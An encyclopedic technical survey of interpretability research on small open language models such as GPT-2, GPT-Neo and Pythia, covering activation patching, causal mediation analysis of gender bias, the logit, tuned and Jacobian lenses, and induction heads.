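# Interpretability and model editing on small open language models before 2023

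## The open models and how they compute a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, on a very large body of text until it predicts well. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network follows, so interpretability research tries to recover it from the network's internal numbers. Model editing, a related field, changes what a model does by altering its weights directly, without further training. For example, an edit might change a model's prediction for the location of the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

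Between 2020 and 2022, much of the best-known work in interpretability and model editing used models that were small for their time: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). The largest models of early 2022 had more than 500 billion. Researchers used the small models to track how predictions form layer by layer, explain one grammatical behaviour in terms of 26 components, and rewrite thousands of facts. None of these models was trained to follow instructions or produce answers that people like, so it is unclear how far the findings generalize. The choice of models depended heavily on which ones outsiders could obtain.

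### Which models outsiders could download

Reading or changing a model's internal values requires its weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages during 2019 because it worried about misuse of machine-written text. The 124-million-parameter version came out in February, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The 1.5-billion version, GPT-2 XL, followed on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

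OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 in 2020. Outsiders sent a prompt to a paid interface and received text, along with the probabilities of a few likely tokens if they asked for them. This was enough to test what the model does, though with gaps. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) relied on an outside estimate of the sizes of the four GPT-3 models on sale (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) because OpenAI had not confirmed them. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) compared its own 175-billion-parameter model with the largest GPT-3 model on detecting hate speech. In one setting, the OPT model scored 0.759 and GPT-3 scored 0.354, where 1 is perfect. One of the researchers' two guesses about the cause was that the interface contained safety controls absent from the original GPT-3, but they could not check this from outside.

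After GPT-2, the first open models widely used in this research came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that works in public on a Discord server. The group began in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3 (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*), and it produced GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Each was the largest publicly available English GPT-type model when it appeared, except for the 11-billion-parameter Megatron-LM, which did worse than much smaller models. In 2022 Meta released OPT, limiting the 175-billion-parameter version to researchers who applied for it, and the BigScience workshop released the multilingual BLOOM.

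| Model | Parameters | Weights released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | February to November 2019 |
| GPT-3 | up to 175B | not released |
| GPT-Neo | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B | March 2021 |
| GPT-J | 6B | May or June 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20B | February 2022 |
| OPT | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B | May 2022 |
| OPT-175B | 175B | May 2022, on request |
| BLOOM | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B, 176B | July 2022 |

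Most of the dates from 2021 onward, and BLOOM's sizes, come from the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023). It dates GPT-J to June 2021, while the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) dates it to May.

By the summer of 2022, a researcher could download a model about as large as GPT-3, but running one that large was difficult. GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter and runs on an ordinary laptop. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues recommended two high-end consumer graphics cards or one professional card just to generate text, and considerably more for further training. They defended the release partly by arguing that earlier open models had made new research possible, with the logit lens and the work on locating facts in GPT-2 XL among their examples. They also argued that many of the most interesting capabilities appear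 only above a certain size, which is a reason against relying on the smallest models.

Every model in the table is a base model, trained only to predict the next token. A base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer or may add more questions, because its training data also contains lists of questions. Researchers therefore phrase their prompts as unfinished sentences whose next word is the answer. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train a base model further on examples of requests and suitable responses. BigScience made BLOOMZ from BLOOM this way in November 2022. In preference training, people compare pairs of outputs. Developers usually fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons, then train the language model towards outputs that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 from early 2022, went through both kinds of training.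 Both change the model's weights but can leave its architecture, meaning the layers and the order of operations, as it was.

### One prompt through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a reader would complete with "Mary". GPT-2 first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. This example has 14, one for each word and one for the comma. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the embedding, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

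The resulting vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds something. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from an MLP (multilayer perceptron). For a given token position, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

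h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The embedding plus the position vector is h(0).

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The head takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes it through its own matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Separate sets of parameters determine where a head attends and what it copies from there. At the final "to", a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can bring information about that name to the position where the model makes its prediction. Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero,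 so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

The MLP works on each position separately. In the formula of Meng and colleagues its output is

m(l) = W_proj σ(W_fc γ(a(l) + h(l−1)))

Here γ rescales the incoming vector to a standard size, W_fc expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072, σ is a nonlinear function that suppresses most negative values, and W_proj reduces the result to 768 numbers. In GPT-2, the MLP's input includes what attention has just added. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B instead run attention and the MLP in parallel, both on h(l−1). This speeds up training (by 15 per cent in one codebase, according to Black and colleagues) and does not change the update equation.

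After the last layer the model again rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. To turn logits into probabilities the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, regardless of the other 50,255 logits. Over 100,000 sentences built like the example, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of cases. The right name's mean probability was still only 49 per cent, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". Researchers often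 prefer to measure the logit difference because it separates the choice between the names from the question of whether a name comes next at all.

Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

h(12) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(12) + m(12)

Each a(l) is itself the sum of 12 head outputs. Leaving constant terms aside, the vector that determines the prediction is therefore the sum of 157 parts: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Multiplying any one part by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores it raises most. These figures are approximate because of the final rescaling. They also measure only a part's direct contribution, and an early head may matter mostly because later heads use its output.

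### Observing a value and intervening on it

A researcher who has the weights can record any of these vectors while the model runs. A common tool in 2020 was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, from the vectors at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues based their method on this objection in their 2020 conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They argued that a probe finds only a correlation, and that showing what the model uses requires an experiment that changes something inside it.

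The simplest such experiment is zero ablation. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, runs the rest of the network and measures how the prediction changes. But zero is an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same vector to every sentence and later layers depend on it, removing it can do damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. The average keeps what is constant across those texts and removes what varies, so the choice of texts determines what the ablation tests. Their reference texts were sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the useful information that one of the names occurs twice.

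Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from another run. The two prompts usually differ in one respect, such as whether John or Mary gives the drink.

A made-up example shows how the three methods compare. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on the original sentence is 3.5, with one head contributing 2.5 and the rest of the model 1.0. Suppose too that the head contributes 0.5 on average over the reference sentences, and −1.5 on the sentence in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference to 1.0, a drop of 2.5. Mean ablation lowers it to 1.5, a drop of 2.0. Patching in the head's value from the other sentence lowers it to −0.5, a drop of 4.0, and the model now gives "John" the higher logit. All three drops are valid measures of the head's importance, but they measure the effects of different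 changes: removing the head's output, removing only the part of it that depends on the sentence, and replacing it with output that favors the other name.

The example assumes that the rest of the model stays at 1.0. In a real network, the altered residual stream also changes the outputs of later layers, so the measured effect combines the head's direct contribution with its indirect effects through those layers. Path patching, a refinement from the work on GPT-2 small, separates the two. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, by corrupting the input and then restoring one clean value to see whether the right answer returns. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL is based on this idea.

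### An early precedent: gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the conference paper, gives the fullest account of how this kind of intervention came to language models. Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, and the paper explains it with a medical example. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the change of input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

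Their test case was the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The experimenters measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it had with "man". This is the same technique as activation patching. They measured the direct effect by changing the word and holding the neuron at its original value. They could run the same sentence through the model under any intervention, so they did not need to estimate these effects statistically from different subjects. A drug trial does, because it cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

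To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. To study attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences about pronouns, and patched the attention weights, which determine where a head attends, not what it copies. They tested the four sizes of GPT-2 and a compressed version with 82 million parameters. They list the two smallest official versions at 117 and 345 million parameters, while OpenAI gives 124 and 355 million. The total effect on Winobias mostly grew with model size, from 0.25 in GPT-2 small to 1.05 in GPT-2 XL. On the professions prompts, the effect showed no steady trend with size, though it was again by far the largest in GPT-2 XL. A GPT-2 small with random weights showed almost no effect, so the bias comes from training.

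The main finding was that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect on Winobias as patching all of them, and the first six heads that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. Patching 4 per cent of the neurons was enough to match the full effect, and more than half of those neurons were in the embedding and the first layer. Many of the remaining components reduced the effect when added. The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right, but results were mixed for BERT-type models, which fill in blanks.

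The result about the ten heads calls for some caution because the authors by default report results on filtered data, which excludes sentences where the total effect was negative or weakest. For GPT-2 small, filtering left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences. On the unfiltered set, the total effect was 0.115, less than half the filtered figure. The concentration in a few heads is therefore a finding about sentences on which the model was clearly biased.

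Heads and neurons also differed in how their effects combined. For heads, the separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect, with gaps between 0.7 and 11.3 per cent across the GPT-2 models. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching all neurons together gave 112.3, so adding up the results of single-neuron patches would have missed nearly all of the effect. Vig and colleagues interpret this as synergy. Some of it may come from the measure, because ratios multiply. If each of two neurons doubles the ratio, each has an effect of 1 alone, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. Vig and colleagues say that their results also hold under other measures.

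The two later studies that intervened on GPT-2 most extensively both build on this work. Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalization of it, and Meng and colleagues use the same notion of an indirect effect to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact.

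## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The vector that determines GPT-2's prediction is a sum, and each layer adds to it. The partial sum after any layer has the same length as the final vector, so a researcher can put it through the model's last steps as if it were the final one. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 XL and named the method the logit lens.

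GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and the usual vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses one matrix twice: to turn tokens into vectors at the start and, transposed, to turn the final vector into logits. The first vector therefore stands for a token and the last for a prediction, both in terms of the same matrix. The post asked whether the vectors in between also make sense when read this way. For the residual stream h(l) after layer l, the lens computes

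logits(l) = W_U norm(h(l))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Layer normalization has two steps. It subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The post works with the vectors after the first step and before the second, while later papers usually write the full normalization. The logits become probabilities in the ordinary way.

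The logit lens needs no training, only the model's weights and a modest computer. The *transformer-utils* package, which implements the method, can load a 2.7-billion-parameter model in an ordinary Google Colab notebook with about 12 GB of memory.

### What the lens shows in GPT-2 XL

The post's main example is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which appeared after GPT-2's release. After "model with 175", intermediate layers give "million" and later layers give a comma, while the correct next word is "billion". After "GPT-3, an aut", an early reading is "oreceptor", and later layers give the correct "oregressive". Readings after "GPT-3, an" include "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but sensible. With depth, the readings usually change from nonsense to words of the right part of speech or register, and then to good guesses, though some passages skip a stage.

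Looking only at the top token hides most of the distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank that each layer gives to the model's eventual first choice. By the middle layers, that token was usually near the top of the list. A third measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole distributions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

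In GPT-2, the lens's readings mostly converged smoothly toward the final output, with one large jump at the first layer. Before that layer, the lens returns the input token itself. Immediately after it, the reading was already closer to the final output than to the input, and the input token was almost never the top reading again. The post concluded that GPT-2 converts its input to a prediction at once and refines it in the remaining layers.

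This is hard to square with copying, where the model needs an earlier token intact. The post tested a text of two sentences. The first says that people sometimes mean a state of matter by "plasma", and the second begins "Other times, when people say", so the next word should be "plasma" again. GPT-2 XL correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word stays far down the list until the last few layers. Some representation of it must survive in a form that the lens does not show at that position. (Attention heads that copy repeated text are the subject of the next section.)

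Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, objected to the claim that the model discards its input, and nostalgebraist weakened the claim in an addendum. KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped and does not add up along a path as lengths do. The picture of a jump away from the input followed by a smooth approach to the output was therefore misleading. When nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input instead, it still jumped after the first layer, but by far less. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" in the input was strikingly well preserved.

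According to the addendum, early layers may keep rare or surprising tokens available for later copying, but "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved at their first appearance in the other passage. The evidence still supports a narrower version of the original observation, that the input token soon stops being the top reading. However, this evidence comes from one person inspecting plots of a few passages, with no averages over a large body of text.

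### Why neighbouring layers are readable in the same way

The lens works only if a direction in the residual stream means roughly the same thing after layer 20 as after layer 48. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, but the post gives two reasons to expect it. The first is the residual connection. A layer that outputs zero leaves the vector as it was, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer changes them. The second is weight decay, which is common in training and penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If a computation needs a total change of 4, making it in one layer incurs a penalty of 4² = 16, while spreading it over four layers that each contribute 1 incurs a total penalty of 4. Training should therefore favor many small steps.

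Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found some support for this picture in Pythia 6.9B, a later open model. At every layer, at least 95 per cent of the vectors added to the residual stream pointed in a direction that reduces prediction error. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in magnitude, but much stronger than between random vectors. Deleting any one layer except the first barely changed the model's overall error. These results do not test the role of weight decay. As the post's author pointed out, the explanation also wrongly predicts that early layers will look like the input and change gradually.

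A model could easily hold the same information and defeat the lens. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and ignore normalization. The logit for "billion" is the first number and the logit for "million" is the second. A middle layer arrives at (3, 1), so the lens reads "billion" with a probability of 88 per cent. Now suppose the next layer turns the vector by 90 degrees:

(x, y) → (−y, x), so (3, 1) → (−1, 3)

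The lens now gives "million" a probability of 98 per cent. The model has lost no information, because a later layer can turn the vector back to (3, 1) and output "billion". A residual layer can make the first rotation by adding (−4, 2), and the later layer can reverse it by adding (4, −2). Each addition is longer than the vector it changes, so the argument from small steps makes such rotations unlikely, but it does not rule them out. When one occurs, the lens can give a wrong token a higher probability than it would have given the right one.

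### Where the lens fails

In May 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that tried the lens on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It worked for GPT-2 but poorly for EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. The notebook therefore introduced an extension that runs the intermediate vector through the model's own last layer before reading it:

logits(l) = W_U norm(h(l) + F(h(l)))

where F(h(l)) is what the last layer would add if it received h(l) directly. This helped only partly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

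Forum comments under *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* report that the token embeddings of the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo nearly all point the same way. Their average cosine similarity with one another is 0.960, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. One commenter traced this to a large constant vector shared by all the embeddings. When the lens reads an embedding directly, it returns the input token in GPT-2, but in GPT-Neo it returns whichever token has the longest vector. The shared vector explains this failure, but nobody in the thread showed that it also explains the lens's behavior at later layers.

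The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of these models' layers, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token. GPT-2 XL shows the opposite pattern, so the post's idea that GPT-type models immediately convert their input to a prediction does not hold for open models in general, at least judging by this lens.

The readings can also be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions and compared each layer's averages with those of the final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means a typical token in the final output gets about 16 times the probability the lens gives it. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia's 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models differ by 0.0068 bits.

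The bias affects how to interpret a sequence of readings. The 2020 post describes them as what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues object that the readings move in a direction an observer can predict, which a rational agent's beliefs should not do.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens in effect sets the outputs of all later layers to zero. Zero is as arbitrary a choice here as it is in zero ablation. Belrose and colleagues replaced the zero with a learned vector b, and added a learned matrix A to correct for changes of coordinates between layers:

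tuned lens(h(l)) = logit lens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Belrose and colleagues call the pair A(l) and b(l) the translator for layer l. In the rotation example, A(l) would rotate back by 90 degrees, and b(l) would be zero. For a model as wide as GPT-2 XL, each translator has about 2.6 million parameters. A separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 80 million, and they found that training one took longer and often gave worse predictions.

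Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the translators, to minimize the average of

KL(final output ‖ tuned lens output)

Each translator learns to match the model's own output distribution rather than predict the next word in the text, because training on the next word could teach it facts about language that the model has not learned. Each translator starts as the identity, so it is initially equivalent to the logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

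Belrose and colleagues trained lenses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, and tested them on 16.4 million tokens per model. The tuned lens had lower perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) than the logit lens in every comparison. It also had much less bias and gave readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

An experiment by Belrose and colleagues bears on whether findings from base models carry over to tuned ones. They trained a lens on Meta's base model LLaMA 13B and applied it without further training to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On ordinary text, the LLaMA lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations from a preference-training dataset, there was no significant difference between the two lenses. Instruction tuning apparently changed the coordinates of the residual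 stream little. The comparison covers only one pair of models and does not show that they compute the same things.

### Whether a translator shows what the model uses

A tuned lens is a kind of probe, so it may pick up information that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens's output, removed each one from the model by mean ablation, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. They also tested, on Pythia 160M, whether an intervention moves the lens's output and the model's output in the same direction. Agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and it was better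 in later layers for both lenses.

These tests support the claim that the tuned lens relies on features that influence the output, but they do not show that it reveals the steps in between. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that an attention head scores low under both the logit lens and the tuned lens if its output becomes an answer only after a later MLP processes it, because no linear translation reproduces what the MLP does.

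*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficulty, which comes from the tuned lens's training objective. The paper compares lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including on prompts that require an unstated step. In one, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". On a depth scale of 0 to 100, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gives both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, its training rewards predicting the answer as early as possible and doesn't reward showing "Mars".

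In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Removing the vector b made its readings almost the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage at those depths came from a constant that does not depend on the text. Low perplexity in early layers is therefore poor evidence that a prediction has already formed there, although nobody has shown that the translators for GPT-2 or Pythia behave the same way.

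### The Jacobian lens and current uses

Gurnee and colleagues build directly on the 2020 method. They call their Jacobian lens a "principled refinement of the logit lens". It also inserts a matrix before the normalization and unembedding,

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h(l)))

but calculates the matrix instead of training it to match an output. Each entry of J(l) records how much one number in the final residual stream changes when one number at layer l changes slightly. The published lens averages these rates over token positions, including the effect on later positions, and over 1,000 prompts. Setting J(l) to the identity gives the logit lens. In the rotation example, J would be the turn back by 90 degrees, the same matrix as the ideal translator, but it would come from the later layer's actual effect on the vector.

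Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unstated intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four, and the tuned lens came last. On the multi-step questions, removing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigns to the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. However, through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens was the best. The best lens therefore depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice and say that it captures much of the same content in later layers.

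It is unclear whether the Jacobian lens helps on the small models where this work began. A LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main measure was recovery of the model's next token, on which Gurnee and colleagues also report that their Jacobian lens does worse. The logit lens also did better in a second test, which is more troubling for the Jacobian lens because it used tokens one to five places ahead. The post fitted its lenses on 30 and then 150 sequences, though Gurnee and colleagues reported good results with as few as 10 prompts on their much larger model. They say they do not know how the structure they found depends on model size.

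The same post describes a problem with scoring lenses by rank. GPT-2's final step adds a constant to each token's logit, and this constant correlates at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A lens can therefore score well by favoring commas and other common tokens.

All these lenses are also limited to single tokens from the vocabulary, so in one of Gurnee and colleagues' transcripts the idea of blackmail appears only as "black". Patchscopes avoids this by inserting the intermediate vector into a second prompt and letting a model continue in ordinary text. However, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses* that when the output makes no sense, the fault may lie with the original model, the model doing the explaining or the second prompt.

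The plain logit lens is still used on much larger open models. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) applied it to Meta's Llama-3 and found that the intermediate vectors for Chinese text, arithmetic and code were often closest to English tokens with a corresponding meaning. Interventions in this shared space predictably changed outputs for other types of data, which is evidence that the model uses that space. In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reran one analysis with tuned lenses instead of the logit lens and found no sign that the choice mattered much. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to look for traces of fine-tuning.

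The Jacobian lens has had mixed results as a detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether its readings at the start of a response predict that a model will emit a particular marker. Performance was measured by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Anthropic's readout, the median over four benchmarks was 0.531. An extended word list raised it to 0.717, so the result depended heavily on which words the researchers looked for. Even with the longer list, one benchmark remained near chance.

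## Induction heads and learning from context

The logit lens reads the residual stream at one token position at a time, so it cannot show how information gets there from earlier in the text. When GPT-2 XL completed the second "plasma", attention must have brought the word forward from the first sentence. The best-known component that does this kind of work is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model repeat a sequence from earlier in its input. Given a text of the form

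[A][B] … [A]

where A and B can be any two tokens, an induction head raises the logit of B.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic discovered these heads in very small models and named them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to improve its predictions using text earlier in the same input, without changing its weights. Later tests on open models confirmed that the heads exist but found that they play a smaller role than Olsson and colleagues proposed.

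### How two heads complete a pattern

Both papers use the opening of the first Harry Potter book as a test text because it keeps repeating the name "Dursley". The tokenizer in Anthropic's models splits "The Dursleys" into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the model has read the name once and must predict the token after a later "D". In the pattern above, A is "D" and B is "urs".

In the first step, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about the token there. The residual stream at the earlier "urs" then records both "urs" and the "D" before it. In the second step, the induction head, in a later layer, operates at the second "D" and compares the current token with the preceding token recorded at each earlier position. It finds a match at "urs", attends to that position and raises the logit of "urs".

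This procedure works for names that never appeared in the training data, since it relies only on the text in the model's context. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token and add almost nothing.

### Query-key and output-value matrices

Elhage and colleagues describe each attention head with two matrices, one for where it attends and one for what it copies. Let x_i be the residual-stream vector at position i. The head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention score from position i to position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

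score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The head turns the scores into attention weights in the same way that the model turns logits into probabilities. A fourth matrix, W_O, then acts on the weighted average of the values:

output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK is the query-key matrix and W_OV is the output-value matrix. In GPT-2 small, queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each, while the residual stream has 768. Each head therefore reads from and writes to a small part of the stream, and different heads can use different parts without interfering.

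A single layer is not enough because, in the first layer, x_j contains only the token at position j and possibly its position. The score from the later "D" to "urs" cannot depend on what came before "urs", because no head has written that information there yet.

A one-layer model without MLPs can learn only two kinds of rule. One kind predicts the next token from the current one. The other kind, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, uses an earlier token and the current token together to make some third token more likely. For example, a head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep … in mind". The same head might attend from "at" to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay". But the head copies the same information from "keep" wherever it attends from, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers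 found errors of this kind in their trained models.

One-layer models can copy tokens. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. However, these heads copy a token only to places where the training data makes it a plausible next word, whereas an induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text.

### Composition between layers

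Heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first layer, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. In Q-composition and K-composition, an earlier head's output changes the later head's queries or keys, and so where it attends. In V-composition, it changes the values, and so what the later head copies.

Induction heads in these small models use K-composition. Write e(t) for the embedding of token t. After the previous-token head has acted, the residual stream at "urs" includes

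e(urs) + W_OV(previous-token head) e(D)

The induction head's score from the later "D" to this position then includes the term

e(D)ᵀ W_QK(induction head) W_OV(previous-token head) e(D)

At most other positions, the final e(D) is the embedding of a different token. The head works if training makes this term large when the two tokens are the same and small otherwise. Suppose the matching position has a score of 8 and 99 other positions have a score of 0. The matching position then receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99), or 97 per cent, of the attention. With a score of 5, it would receive only 60 per cent.

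To find which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of each pair and measured the size of the product. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK(later) W_OV(earlier)‖ / (‖W_QK(later)‖ × ‖W_OV(earlier)‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model they analysed most closely, they found significant K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and no other significant composition. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token. A software bug caused an error in the published diagram of these values, which the researchers later corrected.

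To test the heads' behaviour without relying on that diagram, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that normal word statistics were useless. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had come next in the previous repetition. They also checked the eigenvalues of the matrices that should do the matching and the copying. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, as matching and copying require, and the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both. Elhage and colleagues do not consider this a proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it copies.

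Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the account more directly in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Working with two-layer attention-only models, Redwood replaced a head's real attention weights with idealized ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the increase. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65 per cent. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 points, which left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

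### A sudden change early in training

Tracing matrices in this way is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must do two things:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to earlier tokens that came right after a copy of the current token or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

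To measure in-context learning, they took each model's average loss on the 500th token of a text and subtracted its average loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a model that uses context well has a lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th. If the loss is lower by 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability.

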